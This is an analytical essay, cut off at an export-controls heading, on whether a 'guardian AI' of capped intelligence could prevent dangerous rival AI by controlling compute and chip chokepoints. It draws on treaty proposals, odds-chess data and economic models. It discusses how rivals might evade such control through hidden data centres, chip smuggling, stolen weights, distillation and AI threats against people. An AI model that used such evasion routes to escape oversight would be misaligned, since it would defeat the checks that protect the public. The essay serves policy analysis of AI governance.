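# Control of Compute and Chokepoints as a Substitute for a Guardian AI's Superior Intelligence

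## Guardian AI and the proposal to rely on resources

A guardian AI is an artificial intelligence system meant to prevent anyone from creating a dangerous rival AI. Nobody has built one. The idea comes from people who expect machines far more intelligent than humans, think nobody yet knows how to make them safe, and doubt that laws and treaties will stop everyone from building them before they can be made safe. Here, "rival" covers any person, group, state or AI system that tries to build or run an AI the guardian forbids.

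A guardian AI may need to be more intelligent than any rival, since a rival that can out-think it can presumably also deceive it, but a guardian that intelligent is itself the sort of machine its designers fear. Some designs therefore include a capability cap, a deliberate limit on the guardian's intelligence, which means a rival might catch up. The guardian could instead draw its strength from controlling resources. Modern AI needs scarce, expensive chips, large buildings to house them and a great deal of electricity, and a guardian that controlled these could perhaps withhold them from a rival without understanding the rival's ideas. Whether such control can substitute for superior intelligence is an open question, and few people have written about it directly.

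### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The best-known guardian is the AI Nanny, proposed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes it as having general intelligence somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to online and physical surveillance systems all over the world, control a huge force of robots, and be connected to factories, cars and buildings. It would choose its actions by calculating which best served an explicit set of goals.

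Several of those goals restrain the Nanny itself. It is strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly changing its general intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It must block technologies that would threaten its work. It must also hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure that Goertzel admits is somewhat arbitrary. The Nanny's purpose is to gain time before the Singularity, the point at which machines far beyond human intelligence transform the world. Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, also allows for a permanent version that forestalls the Singularity for good.

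Goertzel argues for building a Nanny because nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology, and as it advances, smaller groups can do more damage with less money and skill. He expects human institutions to become steadily worse at monitoring all this. He also argues that a Nanny would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI with a reliably good outcome, and that permanently stopping technological progress is undesirable anyway. He calls the last claim a value judgment and the others likely but uncertain. The monitoring claim matters most for the question of intelligence, because it is his reason for wanting a machine to do the job.

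Goertzel also collected objections, one of which concerns the capability cap. If someone creates a technology smarter than the Nanny, how will the Nanny recognize it in time to stop it? He replies that the Nanny is assumed to be significantly smarter than people, and compares it to a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees.

That reply answers only part of the objection. It explains how the Nanny might see through human engineers who are still working toward a dangerous machine, but not what happens once a rival matches it in intelligence. Goertzel notices this gap in passing when he discusses Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems will tend to seek resources and power. He says that the argument applies to systems competing with near-equals, and that the Nanny would have none unless someone managed to "sneak past its defenses" and build one. The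 proposal's only defense against near-equals is therefore to prevent anyone from building them.

The 200-year term makes this harder. The Nanny is designed not to raise its own intelligence rapidly, and Goertzel accepts that it could not make itself dramatically smarter. Meanwhile, the people under its care have two centuries to work out how to build something better, which is the purpose of the arrangement. If their research goes well, the gap between what they can build and what the Nanny can understand shrinks every decade. The Nanny might keep pace by growing slowly, since only rapid change is inhibited, but Goertzel does not develop the idea.

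### A nanny without general intelligence

Alexey Turchin, who writes on global catastrophic risks, has proposed a guardian AI whose power would come from data and other resources rather than general intelligence. He objects that Goertzel's Nanny is still superintelligent, so its builders would have to solve the control problem they hoped to postpone. Turchin's "narrow AI Nanny" would use narrow AI, software that outperforms people within one field, such as recognizing faces, breaking codes or playing the board game Go, and has no ability outside it.

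In Turchin's scheme, an organization first uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over every other power. He thinks the most likely candidate is the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower. The organization then turns its tools into a worldwide "AI police" that identifies the people and companies capable of forbidden research, places monitoring instruments in every laboratory that could carry it out, and looks for early signs of danger, much as predictive policing does with ordinary crime. Turchin presents this as the logical course for a hypothetical rational agent, not as a recommendation, and warns that it could start a world war or end in a corrupt global tyranny.

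The scheme is fragile even on its own terms. Turchin expects any decisive advantage from narrow AI to last perhaps a year at most, so the police would have to be in place quickly. He also sees a later dilemma, in which a world authority that refuses to adopt more advanced AI may fail to foresee new dangers, but adopting it brings back the problem of control. Any guardian with a capability cap faces the same dilemma.

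A further difficulty is that the police would mostly watch researchers and laboratories, and somebody has to decide which research is dangerous. That judgment seems to require the general understanding that a narrow system lacks, so a guardian of limited intelligence would be better off watching something it can count.

### Compute and its four properties

Compute, meaning the computing power used to train or run AI and the hardware that supplies it, is the most promising thing to count. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets the weights by feeding data through the network, measuring the error in the output, and changing the weights slightly to reduce it, an enormous number of times. The finished weights make up the model and, like any other file, are easy to copy. Inference is running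 the finished model to answer a question or steer a machine.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, and analysts often convert different kinds of hardware into "H100-equivalents" to add them up. A thousand H100s would take between eleven and twelve days at full speed to perform 10^24 FLOP, but real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at full speed. A regulator can use these units to set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a run is forbidden or needs supervision. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report runs above 10^26 operations.

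*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through its hardware. Part of that case is that compute matters to AI progress. The training compute of notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 onward, and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Developers paid for this growth because it produced better systems. A network's basic error tends to follow a power law, so each doubling of compute cuts it by roughly the same fraction. Particular skills are less predictable and can appear suddenly. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, so a model's training compute is only a rough guide to what it can do.

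The other part of the case is that compute is unusually easy to govern. Sastry and colleagues rate four inputs to AI, and the finished model, on four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
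| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute is detectable because frontier training takes thousands of chips in one large installation that uses a lot of power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. In 2023, only about 140 data centers were in the class above 100 megawatts. But an owner could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal what the chips inside are computing.

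Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip that is busy with one task is also unavailable for another. A published algorithm, by contrast, is available to anyone who downloads it. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up the speed, memory and bandwidth of each type, while no comparable measure exists for the quality of a research team. The supply of compute is also concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a later brief from UN scientific advisers, also describes compute as quantifiable and concentrated.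 It lists the location of compute, and its division between training and inference, among the things that outsiders can verify now or in the near future.

The low scores in the table's last column matter as much as the high scores in the first. Training a model takes far more compute than using it once. Running one copy may take only a few dozen chips, and a thief can carry the weights out on a storage device. A guardian that watches large installations would therefore probably notice a rival training a frontier model, but could easily miss one running a stolen copy.

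Sastry and colleagues address "policymakers", a term they use for governments, company executives and international coalitions. They do not discuss a guardian AI, so applying their argument to one is an inference. The inference holds for the hardware, because the four properties belong to the chips and the industry, regardless of who is monitoring them. A guardian AI could measure power use as easily as an official with the same meter. Counting chips also takes much less intelligence than judging research, which makes compute suitable for a guardian of capped intelligence to monitor. However, someone would have to give the guardian the right to enter data centres and the power to switch them off.

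### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a stage in a supply chain that everyone must pass through and that few parties control. TSMC's factories are one example. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) studies how states exploit hubs in global networks of finance and information, and distinguishes two easily confused kinds of power. The chokepoint effect is the power to limit or penalize other people's use of a hub. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few observers could see everyone else, is the power to watch what passes through the hub.

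A state that can obtain information from a network's hubs cannot always cut other states off from the network. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could obtain information from SWIFT, the service through which banks arrange transfers, and could also have other states cut off from it. In internet communications, the United States could oblige companies at the hubs to hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions that would let it demand another state's exclusion. Besides a good position in the network, a state needed legal authority over whoever ran the hub and institutions able to use that authority.

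For a guardian AI, denying access would mean stopping a rival from getting chips, and watching would mean learning who orders chips, how many, and where they end up. The guardian would presumably want to do both, but the two conflict slightly. A buyer that is cut off has a strong reason to look for another supply route, and once it finds one, the guardian can no longer track its purchases.

Either kind of power may weaken over time. Farrell and Newman argue that centralized networks resist change in the short to medium term, partly because a newcomer has to persuade many users to switch at once, but they allow that the networks may change in the longer run. This is stable enough for a treaty that needs to last twenty years, but much less reassuring for a Nanny with a term of two hundred years.

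### Two plans for governments

Nobody has tried a guardian AI, so the nearest evidence comes from detailed proposals for governments to restrain AI by controlling compute. Two are especially useful.

One proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty in which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24, track chips and restrict some research. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

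The limits complement each other, since sixteen H100s at full speed would pass the threshold for supervision in about a week but take two years to reach the banned level. The ban is also strict by current standards, as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues think their treaty would be technically sufficient if it came into force at once, but they concede that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will for it does not exist.

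The other proposal, Plan A, comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July as a recommendation, not a prediction (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. They gather old and new chips into data centers that each side can audit, accept that a small share of chips will stay hidden, and make all AI research public. They then raise a shared limit on AI capability in steps, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published in November, names both proposals as the more durable arrangements that a short slowdown should provide time for.

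These plans bear on a guardian AI because neither assumes that the enforcers are cleverer than the people they police. Chinese and American engineers are each as able as the other country's inspectors. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, explains that the deal has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat as hard as it can. If such a scheme held at the start, it would be because of what the inspectors can see and switch off. A guardian no smarter than its rivals would be in a similar position, so it is reasonable to infer that what helps or defeats the inspectors would often help or defeat the guardian too.

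The comparison has weak points, some of them serious. Neither plan has been in force, so both are evidence only of what careful people think would work. The two governments would also start with courts, police, armies and legal power over many of the companies at the chokepoints, while a guardian AI would have to get all of that from somebody. Farrell and Newman's internet case suggests that this is more than a formality, since the United States had the position but could not use all of it.

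Plan A has no single global regulator. Under Rodriguez and Cox's outline of the plan, each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could verify what the others were doing. Scher and colleagues likewise rely on independent American and Chinese intelligence work, and on whistleblowers. A rival would therefore have to fool several inspectors rather than a single guardian. However, many of the measures in both plans exist because the United States and China distrust each other. A guardian that belonged to neither country could do without some of them if both trusted it, but it is hard to see why they would.

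The capability cap itself may be the largest difference. Human inspectors have no cap and can adopt better tools as their opponents do. They do this extensively in Plan A, where by the mid-2030s AIs as capable as the most gifted humans work inside guarded data centers while AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do. The early years of the plan, when officials mostly locate and count chips, are therefore fairly good evidence about a guardian with limited intelligence. The later years are much poorer evidence, because by then the watchers have become more intelligent along with the systems they watch.

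## How far resources can replace intelligence

### The case for withholding chips

The best argument for a guardian of limited intelligence is that it can withhold something an opponent needs without understanding the opponent. An inspector who keeps enriched uranium away from a would-be bomb maker doesn't need to know how the bomb would work or whether the design is any good. If dangerous AI needs large amounts of compute as a bomb needs uranium, a guardian that controls the compute stops good and bad designs alike, including designs it could never have thought of.

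Controlling compute can replace superior intelligence in a guardian AI only if compute is necessary for building dangerous AI, the rival has no substitute for compute, and the guardian can withhold it. Any of these conditions could fail, and the consequences would differ for each.

If someone found a way to train a dangerous system on a handful of ordinary machines, nothing the guardian controls would help. The main evidence against this possibility is the long record of more compute producing better systems. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses that record to forecast the "time horizon", a measure from the evaluation group METR. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also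 grew at a steady rate. In the paper's model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. If OpenAI's compute grows only as fast as the company projected, the model predicts that AI capable of month-long tasks will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

This is weaker support than it looks, because the model assumes that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms. It can show what follows if compute is the bottleneck, but not that compute is the bottleneck. Even under that assumption, a rival with a fixed stock of chips keeps improving its algorithms, though at a falling percentage rate, and a guardian with a 200-year term has to account for slow progress too.

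If compute is necessary but the rival can replace most of it with better ideas or data, the guardian has to watch researchers as well as chips. That brings back the need to judge research, which a guardian with a capability cap does badly.

Withholding chips can partly fail. A rival that gets a few chips is slowed down, which delays the danger but doesn't remove it. The guardian can ignore what the rival would do with the chips, but it still needs intelligence to anticipate how the rival might get them, and a clever rival will presumably be good at smuggling.

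### More copies of a capped mind

Resources and intelligence partly overlap, because an AI uses compute to think. Suppose a guardian holds 99% of the world's chips, a rival holds the rest, and their models need the same amount of compute per copy. The guardian can then run 99 copies for each of the rival's, or fewer copies that each think for longer.

Thinking for longer might let a capped guardian perform above its cap, but only slightly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models design experiments for AI research. The model under test proposes each experiment, and a separate coding agent runs it on a single H100, with at most 40 hours of chip time in all. The model's score, its "compute multiplier", is the compute the best human expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the compute the model needed. When Opus 5.0 kept thinking between experiments instead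 of sitting idle, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 for 53% more money. That is about the gain that 1.4 months of ordinary progress would have brought. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

More copies help most when the work divides into independent tasks, as when a guardian assigns one copy to each data center. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why research divides less well. Teams can duplicate each other's discoveries, and some steps have to wait for earlier ones, however many researchers are available. Copies of one model also share its biases, so a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

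Trammell writes about AI research, so applying this to a guardian is an inference. The inference holds for recognizing a trick nobody has used before, which is the part of guarding that resembles research. If each copy has a 10% chance of recognizing a disguised data center and the copies err independently, fifty copies all miss it only about 0.5% of the time. If they all err together, they miss it 90% of the time, the same as one copy. Real copies would fall somewhere in between. They are currently much less diverse than a human team, though Trammell expects that developers could eventually make them more diverse than a human team.

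Some tasks may also be impossible however many copies are run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI technology: more research input from each unit of compute, and a smaller share of tasks that only humans can do. It treats the tasks as complements, so extra work on one does not make up for too little work on another. Running more copies is like the first effect, because it adds work without adding to the kinds of task the AI can do. If guarding takes ten kinds of work and the capped mind cannot do one of them, a thousand times as many copies still cannot do it.

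*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes AI agents that carry out research projects and write them up. In a small experiment, the agent Codex repeated eight projects on much faster chips, and its average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that the agent was limited by its ability to design experiments, which better hardware did not improve.

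### The strategy-stealing assumption

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a more general argument for resources in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) could use, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy that wins a similar amount of "flexible" influence, which they can later use for whatever they decide they want. If the AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%, the people can be divided into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group can pursue influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, which leaves people with 99% of it.

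The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games like tic-tac-toe, in which an extra move never hurts. The second player cannot have a guaranteed winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any move and then use that same strategy. The proof doesn't help anyone play, because it doesn't show which moves to make. Similarly, a capped guardian may own everything it needs to copy a superior strategy but be unable to think of the strategy, or to understand it when the rival carries it out.

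Several of the exceptions that Christiano himself lists matter here. One is that aligning AI may be difficult, leaving people without trustworthy AI as capable as the unaligned kind. A guardian has this disadvantage by design, because its intelligence is capped. The cap also prevents it from stealing the most obvious strategy, which is to become more intelligent as fast as possible. That may be a rival's best move, but Goertzel's Nanny, for example, is built not to do it.

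Threats are another exception. An AI can threaten to kill people, who may be unable to make an equivalent threat because the AI is less fragile than they are. This exception still applies even if a guardian is as sturdy as its rival, because the people it protects are not.

Christiano also discusses people who care less than others about the distant future and so will tend to have less influence over it. A guardian would not have this impatience itself, but the public will want chips for medicine, work and entertainment. Chips used for those purposes are unavailable for guarding, while a rival can devote all its resources to winning. The drift of values over time seems to be the exception that applies least, since a guardian that cannot change its goals should not drift, provided the lock on its goals holds for the whole term.

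Even if the assumption held perfectly, it would not be enough for a guardian. Having 99% of the influence is fine for most purposes, but a guardian fails if any rival succeeds once. The symmetry argument is also about average shares, and an average share of 1% could mean a 1% chance of taking everything. If a hundred rivals each had an independent 1% chance, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 63%.

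However, the guardian can do more than imitate others. A party with 99% of the resources has options that a party with 1% lacks, such as inspecting the other's buildings. How much this advantage helps against a more intelligent opponent is partly an empirical question, and chess players have collected data on a similar one.

### Evidence from odds chess

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without some of its pieces. Several developers outside the main Leela Chess Zero project have adapted its open-source program for these games. The human opponent is in the guardian's position, with more material but less skill.

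Chess ratings make the results easier to interpret. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points out of eleven, and grandmasters are mostly at 2500 or more on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. A performance rating is the rating a set of results would normally imply. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the Leela bots, described three matches between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025). Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives results for slower games, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports a public challenge in which the bot gave up its queen in return for a knight.

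| Leela gave up | Speed | Opponents | Leela's result | Leela's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 14 to 2 | |
| Rook | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 9.5 to 4.5 | |
| Rook | Blitz | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses | 2909 |
| Rook | Classical | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses | 2321 |
| Queen for knight | Blitz | Masters and grandmasters, over 400 games | Only one opponent made a plus score | 2582 |
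| Queen | Bullet | Nakamura | Drawn match | |

Blitz here means about three minutes per player, bullet is faster still, and classical was 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move.

An extra rook is normally a winning advantage between masters, but it was not enough for some of the best players alive against the bot. In the queen-for-knight games, only Jeffery Xiong beat the bot, by 20 to 14. So a moderate advantage in material can easily lose to a large advantage in skill. Playing fairly well was not enough either. In Jerusalem, nobody won a rook-odds game with a computer-measured accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90 to 92%.

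More time to think helped the humans a lot. Leela's performance rating at rook odds was about 600 points lower in classical games than in blitz. The figure is rough because the opponents differed between the two formats, but it suggests that a guardian with more time to think than its rival could make up for part of a gap in ability.

*When do brains beat brawn in chess* reports an earlier experiment in which the side with more material did much better. An amateur rated about 1100 played an ordinary chess engine that had given up pieces, and won about 2% of the games with an extra rook, half with two extra bishops, and 90% with an extra queen. Against the Leela bot trained to play without its queen, a human needs to be close to international master strength to break even in blitz. According to a commenter on the piece, an ordinary engine chooses moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly,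 which would make its position hopeless, so it misses most of its real chances. The odds bots are designed to play good but fallible humans, and they choose moves that are hard for such players to answer. By analogy, a guardian tested only against rivals that had never practiced evading it could look far safer than it was.

A large enough material advantage can beat a stronger player when the position is simple. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played about fifteen ordinary games of chess in their life, beat Leela within about nine games by trading pieces whenever possible. Leela had started without its bishops and knights. Each trade makes the material ratio more lopsided and leaves Leela's superhuman search fewer moves to choose from. Kaufman notes that, for the side with less material, being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. Withholding chips is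 similar in that it limits what a cleverer opponent can try.

A full set of chess pieces is worth 39 points by the usual count, in which a pawn is worth one point and a queen nine. Leela still has 30 points without its queen, and 27 without its bishops and knights. A guardian might have a hundred times its rival's resources, a far larger ratio than in any of these games.

Chess also favors the side with more material more than a real conflict would, because both players see the whole board. An amateur with an extra rook always knows where the enemy queen is, whereas a guardian may not know that a data center exists. Leela also cannot hide its pieces, win over its opponent's, or delay the game until it is stronger, but a rival might do the equivalent of all three.

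Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, built the first program to play Fog of War chess, a version with hidden pieces, at a superhuman level. They note that besides the calculation ordinary chess requires, a player must reason about gathering information, what the opponent knows, and what each move reveals. They did not test odds games, in which the stronger player starts with less material, so it is a guess that an extra rook would be worth less in Fog of War chess than in ordinary chess. The guess seems safe, because hidden information gives the more skillful player more ways to use that skill. In one respect, though, extra resources are worth more to a guardian than to a chess player, who still gets only one move per turn with twice the pieces. A guardian with twice the chips can do twice as many things at once.

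### Whether research can replace compute

The rival may be able to avoid the shortage entirely by needing less compute. If a good enough researcher can do with ten experiments what others do with a thousand, withholding compute accomplishes less than it seems to.

Economists describe this kind of trade with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It measures how far the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes and a plentiful one can largely stand in for a scarce one. Below 1, they are complements and the scarce one holds everything back. The usual formula for research effort F, produced from research compute K and labor L, is

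F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and γ sets the weight on compute. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).)

If γ is one half and a rival begins with one unit of each input, F is 1. Suppose the guardian then takes away 90% of the rival's compute. If σ is 2, the rival needs about 2.8 times as much labor to bring F back to 1. If σ is 1, it needs ten times as much. If σ is 0.5, no amount of labor is enough, because F stays below 0.2 however many researchers the rival adds.

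The formula is unrealistic at extremes. With σ at 2, it implies that a rival with no compute could compensate with four times the labor, which is absurd for a field that consists of running programs.

For a while, the best available estimate of σ was 0.7, for labor and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument that used this figure. In the example above, a rival with σ at 0.7 could never exceed about half its former research effort. An estimate from manufacturing is doubtful evidence about AI laboratories.

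*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate is based on how each company's compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. The resulting σ of 2.58 suggests that compute and labor are strong substitutes. With that value, the rival in the example needs only about 2.5 times the labor.

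Whitfill and Wu then tried a different measure of compute. As the leading models grow, the experiments needed to improve them may have to grow too, so progress may depend on how many near-frontier experiments a company can run. They therefore divided research compute by the compute used to train the company's models. This time they estimated σ at −0.10, which is impossible in their economic model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, the rival that has lost 90% of its experiments has also lost 90% of its research effort, no matter whom it hires.

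The two answers come from the same spending record. Over the decade, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute and a shrinking share on wages. The price of a single operation fell steeply relative to wages, so the companies appear to have shifted spending toward compute as it got cheaper, as they would if it could substitute for researchers. However, the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages because the models grew so quickly. By that measure, the companies were spending a larger share on compute as it got more expensive, as they would if they could not do without it.

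Neither figure deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu relied on one report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and assumed that research used a third as much compute as training at every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they say the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is less certain than its standard error suggests. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices another way. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, even though the estimate went from above 1 to below 1.

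Later work has not settled which version is right. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed and says it is unclear whether experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow.

Some direct evidence suggests that judgment can save compute, at least on small problems. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the compute multiplier rose about 85-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 5.5, which matched the human experts' results with 2.3 times less compute. The tests used one H100 at a time. Scher and colleagues' treaty would let anyone keep sixteen, so a rival could run sixteen such projects at once without a permit, unless the treaty's limits on research prevented it.

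But these were problems with quick, clean feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The models were also recombining known methods. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. A rival with only a hundredth of the usual compute might need something new.

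Many good ideas also work well only at a large scale. An essay from the research group Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A rival confined to small runs would get less from a discovery like that and might not recognize it. Some ideas that look good in small runs also disappoint in large ones.

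The same essay describes a method that needs less compute, distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. A rival that uses distillation benefits from the compute someone else used to train the large model. A guardian that permits any powerful model to operate therefore has to control who can collect that model's outputs, as well as who can buy chips.

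The labor could itself be artificial, which raises the question of whether AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips could improve themselves fast enough to take off. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues calculate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that progress would feed on itself if each one-point rise on a standard index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain is 9% and rising. If that is right, a rival with a hidden stock of chips would not take off today, but a guardian could not count on that still being true in a few years.

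Unlike human labor, artificial labor is vulnerable to the loss of chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers is the compute available to run them, multiplied by the quality of the algorithms and divided by the compute needed to run one copy. Experiments also need chips, so taking chips away from a rival reduces both its AI researchers and its experiments. The rival could still hire people, whom a guardian cannot switch off by controlling chips, or find algorithms efficient enough to run many AI researchers on a few chips.

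## Controlling the supply of chips

A guardian trying to keep chips from a rival can act at the factory, at the point of sale, or after a buyer has installed them. The factory is the easiest place because very few companies can make advanced AI chips.

### From lithography machine to server

Designers such as Nvidia draw the circuits for AI chips, pay other companies to make the chips, and sell them. Each chip starts as part of a polished silicon disc called a wafer. A lithography machine prints circuit patterns on the wafer with light, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A fabrication plant, or fab, repeats the printing dozens of times, with etching and coating in between. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processors busy. Packaging joins each processor to its memory. Server makers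 then mount the packaged chips in machines with power supplies, cooling and network connections.

| Stage | Suppliers | What a guardian could refuse | What it could record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML alone for EUV; ASML, Nikon and Canon for older machines | New machines, spare parts, servicing | The location of each machine |
| Fabrication | TSMC for the large majority of advanced AI chips; Samsung and China's SMIC for some | Orders from unapproved designers | Wafers made for each customer |
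| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for nearly all | Memory for unapproved chips | Stacks sent to each packager |
| Packaging | Mostly TSMC, with firms such as ASE and Amkor | Final assembly | The number and serial numbers of finished chips |
| Design | Nvidia is the largest; also AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei | Sales, software updates, support | The first buyer |
| Servers | Many, including Dell, Supermicro, Foxconn and Quanta | Delivery to a customer | The delivery address |

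The chip supply chain is narrowest at the top, with ASML, which sells fabs the machines that print chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that a small number of fabs produce virtually all high-end AI chips. If ASML stopped selling machines, the full effect would take years, because fabs could keep making chips with the machines they have for as long as they could maintain them. It would also restrict the supply of phone processors, which are printed on the same machines. A server maker can refuse a single customer immediately, but that customer can then try another server maker.

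Packaging may be the best stage at which to count AI chips, because every finished chip passes through it and a guardian could check a packager's figures against those of its suppliers. For example, an Nvidia B200 contains eight memory stacks. If a packager received eight million stacks and reported making 500,000 B200s, the guardian would know that enough memory for another 500,000 was unaccounted for. This check is simple bookkeeping, so capping the guardian's capabilities would hardly affect its ability to do it.

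A guardian AI would find it harder to get authority over the chip supply than to do the calculations involved, because the companies are spread across several countries. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, two of the three big makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are South Korean, and most of the leading chip designers are American. The guardian does have one structural advantage. It can block a rival by completely controlling any single stage of production, since the rival needs them all. If it could withhold all HBM, for example, it would matter little who owned the fabs.

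### New chips and chips already sold

Barnett judges that tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking chips already in circulation. New chips come from a few buildings, and each leaves only once, so a guardian can post inspectors at the exits. The manufacturer also has a reason to be honest, because it will need more machines and memory next year. Once sold, a chip can go anywhere in the world and change hands repeatedly, and each handover adds a party that may lie or lose the paperwork. If 95% of handovers are recorded accurately, a chip that has changed hands five times has only a 77% chance of a fully accurate record.

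Even with records of its own sales, Nvidia could not quickly establish where one customer's chips were. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) recounts that when Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, it could not find about 50,000 of them. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia told officials it had visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but it did not give a number. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

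If a guardian counts new chips properly, the uncounted old ones will make up a shrinking share of total compute as they wear out and faster chips are added. If the guardian also cut production, as a strict ban might require, the old chips would stay important for longer.

A large stock of chips would already exist when controls began. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few big data centers, but Barnett points out that the absolute quantity of untracked chips matters as well as the share. If one percent of the stock were untracked, that would be about 220,000 H100-equivalents. A state that expects a ban also has a reason to stockpile chips beforehand, and may refuse to let foreigners count the chips in its military data centers.

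### American export controls as a test

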